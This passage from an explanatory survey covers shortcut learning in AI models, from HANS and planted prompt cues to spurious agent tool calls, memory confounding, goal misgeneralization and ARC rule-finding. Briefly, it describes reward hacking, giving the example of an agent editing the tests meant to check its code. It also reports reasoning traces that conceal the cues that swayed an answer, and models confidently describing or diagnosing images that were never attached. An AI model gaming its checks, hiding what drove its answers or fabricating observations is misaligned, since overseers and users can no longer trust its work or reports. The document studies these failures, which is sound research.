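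If a model ignored the sentences and answered "entailment" a fixed share of the time, its two accuracies in each pair of columns would add up to 100%. The actual sums lie between 86% and 113%, so none of these models could do the task to any useful degree. They differed mainly in how often they answered "entailment". The 70-billion-parameter model almost always did. This may reflect the constituent heuristic, which gives that answer for every one of these sentences, or a general bias toward the label. The 13-billion-parameter model, at least, overused "entailment" on ordinary MultiNLI sentences too.

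The Llama 3 results better support the claim that larger models use shortcuts more. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy on the misleading constituents fell from 40.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 11.1% for the 70-billion one, while accuracy on the entailed ones hardly changed. But Mistral-7B, a small model from another company, scored 75.9% on the same misleading sentences, far more than either 70-billion model. GPT-4 scored 80.0%, twice GPT-3.5's score. How a model was trained evidently mattered more than its size, and the claim describes only two model families under one way of prompting.

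### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking for reasoning before the answer raised accuracy on misleading constituents in seven of the ten models that Yuan and colleagues tested. The large Llama 3 model's accuracy rose from 11.1% to 71.6%, but its accuracy on entailed constituents fell from 83.9% to 48.5%, so part of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often. The sum of the two accuracies rose from 95% to 120%, a real but much smaller gain. GPT-4 got worse on misleading subsequences, as the first table shows.

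Written reasoning can also restate the shortcut as an argument. One premise in the test is "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", and the hypothesis is "The judge knew the lawyer". A model listed the hypothesis among the facts it could infer from the premise, then concluded that the hypothesis was true.

Yuan and colleagues tried to measure such failures with a consistency score, which counts an explanation as inconsistent if a separate inference model finds a contradiction between any two steps. Most models scored below 50%. But the score isn't convincing, because GPT-4 scored only 11.3% on misleading overlap sentences despite answering every question correctly. An explanation of why two sentences differ has to state both of them, and the inference model may count that as a contradiction.

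There is little evidence on the models of 2025 and 2026 that were trained extensively on reasoning. A literature search found no HANS-style test of them. The closest is an analysis in *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of program-generated deductive arguments. The model must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph. True and false statements necessarily appear in the paragraph in some form, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere, so a simple word-overlap rule scores 71.8%.

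The benchmark's developers rescored every model on the questions where this rule can't help. Weak models lost a lot of accuracy and the strongest lost very little. GPT-5.5's lead over the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points, which suggests that GPT-5.5 hardly depends on overlap in these arguments. This is little evidence about other cues, and o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, still lost more than 30 points on the misleading images in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

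Researchers have also tested whether a model's reasoning reveals the cue that influenced it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice prompts. When a cue swayed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Someone reading R1's reasoning would therefore still miss the influence in about four in ten of these cases. The figures don't show that cues sway reasoning models less often.

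Training can teach a model to skip steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small-scale experiments in which models computed expressions such as (a − b) × c modulo 38. The intended method is to compute a − b first, but the answer is always 0 when c is 0, or when c is 19 and a − b is even. Throughout training, the models depended less on the intermediate step in problems with such shortcuts than in the full test set.

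### Cues in the prompt's examples

Through in-context learning, a large language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. These examples can contain spurious correlations, just as a training set can. In the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish the resulting "acquired" shortcuts from "instinctive" ones that a model brings from its training, such as a preference for the first or last option in a list. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter was shifted by a fixed number of places. It decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts and under 3% for every other shift.

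In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts for the models to pick up. Each prompt contained four solved examples, mostly reviews, and every example with one of the labels ended in an irrelevant word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same ending to test texts with the other label. In a control, the planted endings changed accuracy on ordinary test texts by less than five points.

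OPT-13B, the largest model in the study, classified 96.0% of one set of film reviews correctly with an ordinary prompt. The planted word lowered its accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, and the planted sentence lowered it by 33.7. The models also used subtler cues, such as writing style, to predict the label when the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, and the survey repeats this as a general finding. Averaged over the four datasets and both kinds of ending, the accuracy drops for the OPT models come to:

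| OPT model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 18.2 points |
| 6.7 billion | 19.5 points |
| 13 billion | 25.9 points |

Only the largest of the four models stands out, and it had the smallest drop in product reviews with the planted sentence. The paper's other comparison is between two versions of GPT-2. The larger one lost more accuracy in every test, but the smaller one could barely do the task, scoring only 50% to 52% with ordinary prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models that can do the task.

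Still, Song and colleagues cite a plausible reason from earlier work why larger models would be more susceptible. Larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from the prompt, such as the link between a planted word and a label. Four examples also can't show whether the user wants reviews labeled by sentiment or by the planted word, since both fit perfectly. A person would ignore the word because of what they already know about reviews. The models had also learned about reviews, but gave that knowledge too little weight.

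### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Grammar can become a spurious cue when questions on one subject tend to have the same form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that correctly answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" It also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

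To test this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open family of models, on 21,606 statements that link pairs of names, such as a city and its country. Each type of relation had its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the model on pairs in either their usual pattern or the pattern of another relation. The table shows how often the model completed the pair correctly.

| OLMo 2 Instruct | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, words with opposite meanings | Another relation's pattern |
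|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Reversing the sentence's meaning barely affected accuracy, but changing its pattern cut accuracy roughly in half. Model size made no clear difference, except that larger models handled paraphrases in the usual subject area better, with accuracy rising from 53% to 84%.

Shaib and colleagues worded all the statements neutrally, as in "X has an association with Y", so that the words would not reveal the subject. But a composer has a native language, an occupation and a place of birth. If the words don't indicate which is meant, the grammatical pattern is the best remaining clue, and using it is a reasonable reading of the training data. The drop therefore shows that models can learn the correlation, but not that they would use it over a clear statement.

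Results for models in ordinary use are mixed. On a sentiment task, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from another task and the wording was otherwise equivalent. On an inference task, the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Answering without the image

Just as some models classify a hypothesis without reading its premise, others answer questions about an image without seeing it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without attaching them. On average, the models described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt. When asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often named conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack, so a failed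 upload could produce an alarming diagnosis.

The researchers then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how many questions the models can answer from the text alone, because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 31% of its accuracy.

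As with language inference, a model that can solve a benchmark without the images may still use them when it has them, but the benchmark is seriously flawed. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists is unequal, since they had not studied thousands of questions from the same source, but patterns in how the questions were written evidently helped more than seeing the X-rays did.

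The usual check for questions that a model can answer from the text alone is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, so the check misses some of these questions.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training loss. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

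I(A; V | Q)

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image V reveals about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the loss if the question gives no hint of the answer. It adds 0.33 if the wording alone predicts the answer 90% of the time, and only 0.06 at 99%. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on what a model does with them.

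The remedy that worked was adding blank and wrong images to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues showed each training question with its real image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind, and trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across ten models, some of them trained several times, the share of unsupported answers on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

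A side effect was that models sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images. Across four training runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Training on refusals in general did not have the same benefit. As with HANS, the model needed examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

### Tool calls for the wrong reason

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, for example by searching the web or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A shortcut learned this way can affect which tool the agent chooses, even if its final answer is right.

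In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In each experiment, they attached an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, then tested whether the same cue would trigger a search on a maths problem.

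| Cue in training | Test problems | Search calls with the cue | Search calls without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag resembling a web index entry | school maths | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Tag resembling a web index entry | advanced maths | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | school maths | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | advanced maths | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | school maths | 9.5% | 0.0% |
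| Instruction to mark the final answer | advanced maths | 23.4% | 1.7% |

Agents trained without cues rarely searched on maths problems whether or not the cue was present, so the effect came from the correlation in training, not the wording of the cue. The effect also shrank as the correlation weakened. The instruction to mark the answer increased searching on advanced maths by 21.7 points when it always accompanied factual questions in training, by 11.7 points at a correlation of 80%, and not at all at 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest there is a threshold, but each figure comes from a single training run.

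When the researchers instead attached cues that suggest programming to the maths problems, the agent made few unnecessary Python calls on factual questions. During training, it had improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly at all on maths. The researchers infer that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. When they attached the programming cues to the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue also has to suit the tool. Both ideas are plausible, but they rest on two tasks, one small model and 30 training steps.

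The searches often did no visible harm. Accuracy on school maths was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it. The gap was larger for the instruction to mark the answer, with accuracy at 81.6% instead of 93.4%. A developer who looked only at final answers would have seen the second problem but probably not the first.

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge every tool call during training and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. Searches on maths problems with the cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy did not drop. But the reported results for this remedy cover only maths. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well there, so the results don't show that the trained agent still searched when it needed to.

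#### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by editing the tests meant to check its code. The spurious searches are similar because the agent satisfies the training objective without learning the intended rule, and this may not be apparent from the score alone.

The main difference is that in reward hacking the reward itself is wrong. It is high for behaviour the designers would reject, and the agent gains by exploiting it. In the tool experiment, the agent was rewarded for correct answers, which the designers wanted. Unnecessary searches earned nothing extra and persisted because the reward did not penalise them. The problem also appeared only when the test separated the cue from factual questions, whereas reward hacking can be fully visible during training to anyone who inspects the agent's actions.

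The boundary between shortcut learning and reward hacking isn't sharp. The remedy for the searches was to change the reward, as it would be for reward hacking. An agent could also learn from superficial cues when a reward is easy to exploit, and its behaviour would then be an example of both.

### Spurious patterns in an agent's memory

Agents can acquire shortcuts without training if they store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble the current situation. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household robot in a simulated kitchen. A task that involves heating something leads the agent to retrieve records that mention the microwave, and also makes going to the microwave the right action. An agent that goes to the microwave whenever its retrieved records mention one will make mistakes on other tasks.

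The benchmark in the paper covers household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. To find spurious patterns, an algorithm builds a graph of what could have caused what in the agent's records and looks for pairs that are correlated but have no causal path between them. It then divides them into three types:

- **Explicit confounding:** a recorded factor, such as the type of task, causes both the retrieved memory and the right action.
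- **Unmeasured confounding:** the common cause is missing from the records, as with a preference that the user never stated.
- **Collider bias:** two unrelated factors both affect whether the agent stores a record, so they become correlated among the stored records.

The second type is open to doubt, because a correlation with no recorded path may reflect a real cause that nobody recorded.

All four memory systems in the study made agents better at ordinary tasks but also more likely to follow spurious patterns. With one Qwen model on the household tasks, memory raised accuracy from about 52% to between 64% and 86%. It also raised the share of spurious reasoning under unmeasured confounding from about 7% to between 62% and 77%. Some increase was inevitable, since an agent with no memory can't be misled by it, but an increase this large is a reason for caution about systems that select records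 by similarity alone.

Memory also makes the errors last longer, because a stored record can be retrieved in later tasks, while a misleading phrase in an ordinary prompt affects only that conversation. If the agent acts on a misleading record, it stores that action as a new record that seems to confirm the old one. In the experiments, accuracy fell in the steps after a spurious retrieval, though it sometimes partly recovered.

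The proposed correction, CAMEL, works on the lists of numbers that represent the records. It subtracts the average of all records from the same step, which removes what they share because of the situation and keeps what is specific to each. At retrieval, it favours records whose relevance doesn't depend on features that mainly distinguish one step from another. For Llama 4 with a memory system called G-Memory, this changed the results on household tasks as follows:

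| | Without CAMEL | With CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | 83.4% | 91.0% |
| Spurious reasoning, explicit confounding | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Spurious reasoning, unmeasured confounding | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Spurious reasoning, collider bias | 34.2% | 15.8% |

The correction doesn't require a list of spurious cues, but it treats everything the records of one step have in common as irrelevant. In the kitchen, the shared information can include something relevant, such as the fact that the task is to heat something.

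## Whether shortcuts show a deficit in generalization

Shortcuts keep appearing in new kinds of model, and some researchers see them as a sign of a wider weakness. They point out that networks need far more training data than people do and take shortcuts that people avoid. A network that relies on a shortcut has not acquired the ability its developers wanted, however well it scores. On this view, the need for so much data shows that networks are poor at working out from examples which rule will hold in new cases.

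The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the distribution of their training data and break down outside it. He applied the claim to large language models in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025). In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". One of his early examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given an odd number, it still ended its answer in 0. "Always end in 0" fits the training data as well as "copy the last digit" does, so this is the same kind of shortcut as using location to tell the stars from the moons.

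In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the abilities of AI models "jagged" because models do very well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same to a person. In one example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to CTech's report of the interview, he connects this with people's ability to learn from fewer examples, so his version comes closest to the full argument.

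In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Under this definition, a high score that took vast amounts of training data is weak evidence of intelligence.

### Shortcuts in people and animals

The horse Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight, because he had learned to stop tapping when the questioner made a small involuntary movement. The story of the rats that smelled the paint in a maze is weaker evidence, because Geirhos and colleagues cite no published experiment for it. A researcher told one of them the story in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

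Psychologists have studied a related effect, called blocking, in the laboratory. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a second cue, such as a tone, that predicts the food equally well, and the animal sometimes fails to learn about the tone. Rescorla and Wagner's model of conditioning (1972) explains this by making learning depend on surprise:

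change in V_tone = learning rate · (food − (V_light + V_tone))

V measures how strongly a cue predicts food. Once the light fully predicts food, the expression in brackets is zero and V_tone does not grow. Similarly, the networks LaBonte and Muthukumar studied barely learned the core rule because the shortcut had left little loss to reduce.

Geirhos and colleagues also compare shortcuts with rote learning. A student who memorises a chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam on Hannibal than one who tried to understand the period. Essay questions tend to expose the difference, but as long as the exams stay the same, a student who gets good marks by memorising has no reason to change.

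Children's preference for shape looks like a better bias than the networks' preference for texture, but it works only because shape is a core cue for most names of objects. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) gave an unfamiliar object a made-up name and asked two- and three-year-olds which other objects had the same name. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture differed. This preference helps a child learn a word such as "cup" from very few examples, but it would lead the child to mistake a wax apple for a real one just as quickly.

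People do have advantages over rats and networks. In *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, people learned visual categories in a few tens of trials, much faster than rats. They also did better than rats on the nonlinear task, which a weighted sum of the visual features can't solve. Rats scored higher on the linear task, but this may only reflect when the experimenters ended the training. Geirhos and colleagues note that people, too, recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but missing surroundings affect people's answers much less than networks'.

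These cases don't support a general claim that fast learners avoid shortcuts. Fast learners avoid them when their assumptions happen to fit the task.

### What a wrong answer reveals about ability

The argument also assumes that relying on a shortcut shows a missing ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against inferring what a system knows (its competence) directly from what it does (its performance). Babies' poor motor control makes them drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall.

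In other cases the ability really is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one of them. The chimpanzee learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone applies the distinction to adversarial examples, which people may resist only because the changes are too small for them to see. Elsayed and colleagues attacked networks whose input first passed through a model of the retina. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, the attack had to add features that looked doglike to people, and after a brief look, people also classified the picture as a dog. A learner that cannot detect a cue will avoid the shortcut without generalizing any better. By the same reasoning, when a convolutional network avoids the location rule for stars and moons, this is not evidence that it generalizes better.

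Firestone's argument about texture is less convincing. Networks trained on repainted or distorted photographs classify by shape, and Firestone concludes that networks could always have done so but their training never required it. Retraining shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, but not that the original network was already able to. The babies who watched the floating objects, by contrast, had no extra training. The linear classifier that Hermann and colleagues trained on a network's activations is closer to the baby experiment because it left the network unchanged. So is last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, which showed that the network had learned the core cues but gave them too little weight.

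One failure that Firestone considers real is the inability to judge whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance on whether they were the same, which people find trivial. This deficit did not come from a shortcut, because the networks had found no rule that worked even on images like those in training. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, later found that some pretrained transformers learned the relation and applied it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image.

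The human baseline also needs checking. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. On HANS, for example, a model as accurate as the crowd workers would still seem poor compared with the three linguists. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the opposite error of crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain its answers equally well.

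Mitchell also thinks poor testing is part of the problem. In the abstract of a 2025 keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she suggests that AI researchers have neglected the experimental methods psychologists developed to study babies and animals.

### An agent that keeps its skills

An agent can rely on a shortcut and still act capably in a new environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment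 but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on.

To find out what that goal was, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept moving right, so it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different shortcut from the same training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them.

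Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. The probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, is p_agt(τ). Its probability if the agent is following some program that pursues no goal is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

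In a small grid world where any open square could be the goal, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

In CoinRun, then, the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, which confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars. The classifiers are generalizing far beyond their training photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues describe the result as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". Such errors count against the view that networks simply break down outside their training distribution.

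CoinRun is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the researchers moved only the coin. The obstacles still came from the same level generator, so the agent was using its skills in familiar conditions. The experiment doesn't show how well those skills would work after a larger change.

It is also debatable whether the agent made an avoidable mistake, because "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward throughout training. A person would probably go for the coin, but only because they know about coins from other games. In another test, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong until somebody specifies whether colour or shape matters.

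Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using location as a cue until the range of training positions was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that began to pursue the coin after further training on the new levels without any information about rewards. These agents could learn the intended goal, but their original training did not favor it.

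### Puzzles solved by an unintended rule

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test whether a system can find a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows some small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. A right answer does not show that the solver found the intended rule, so Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models to state their rule as well (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025).

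One study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about concepts such as "inside" and "above". In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. Its rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

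The table shows results for three models that could also run Python code.

| Model | Right answers, grids as text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, grids as images | Intended rule stated, grids as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, solved 73.0% of them, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' competence on text and understates it on images, where the models often found the intended rule but could not produce the grid. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites similar evidence that the incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

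The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. This is unlikely, because people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

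People also could not have used the number codes, since they never saw them. But the codes explain only part of the difference. When the models stated a rule that fitted the examples, the rule was unintended about 30% of the time with text and 27% of the time with images.

A model also does not always solve a puzzle the same way. When the researchers ran a subset of the text puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

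In a preliminary test on the original ARC puzzles and the harder ARC-AGI-2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that represent colours with symbols such as "&" and "#". This should not affect a solver that treats the digits as arbitrary labels. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on the original puzzles and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits during training. Symbols may also be harder for a language model to read as a grid, and the model kept more than four fifths of its accuracy on the original puzzles.

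Models have improved rapidly on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a private test set. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of o3, at its high-effort setting, solved 88% of a different set. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models have now exceeded human accuracy on this benchmark, so we can no longer say that networks cannot solve such puzzles. Their analysis of rules does not cover models released after the three in the table, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a newer model uses the intended rules.

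### Whether the need for data has the same cause

A need for data and a tendency to take shortcuts can come from the same bias. Suppose that a share ε of the training examples contradicts a shortcut, and that a network gives it up after seeing k exceptions. The network then needs about

k / ε

examples. If k is 20, that is 2,000 examples when 1% are exceptions and 20,000 when 0.1% are. A learner that prefers the intended rule from the start needs none of the exceptions. A bias towards the spurious cue therefore costs extra data when there are exceptions and produces a lasting shortcut when there are none. This supports the argument that the two problems are connected.

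However, whether the bias is a deficit depends on the task. In the *ZIN* experiments with coloured digits, for example, the method that favoured shape failed when colour was the core cue. People mostly set tasks that suit human assumptions, so we should expect people to need less data than networks on these tasks and to find the intended rule more often.

It is also hard to estimate how much data people use. ImageNet contains little more than a million photographs. A two-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 31 million seconds of visual experience, though almost none of it came with labels. The claim that networks need more data than people do is much better supported for language. At six bytes per word, RoBERTa's 160 GB of pretraining text contains roughly 27 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words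 in 50 years.

After such training, a model can learn a new task from very few examples. On ConceptARC, o3 was given a few examples per puzzle and, without Python, solved 77.1% of the puzzles in text form. People, who saw the puzzles as images, solved a slightly smaller share. But o3 stated unintended rules more often than people did, so learning a task quickly did not lead it to the same rules as people.

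Defenders of the argument can reply that o3 was quick only because of its earlier training, which may have included similar puzzles. GPT-5.2 was less accurate with unfamiliar symbols, which gives this reply some support. To test it, researchers would need puzzles unlike any in the training data and would have to check the models' rules as well as their answers.
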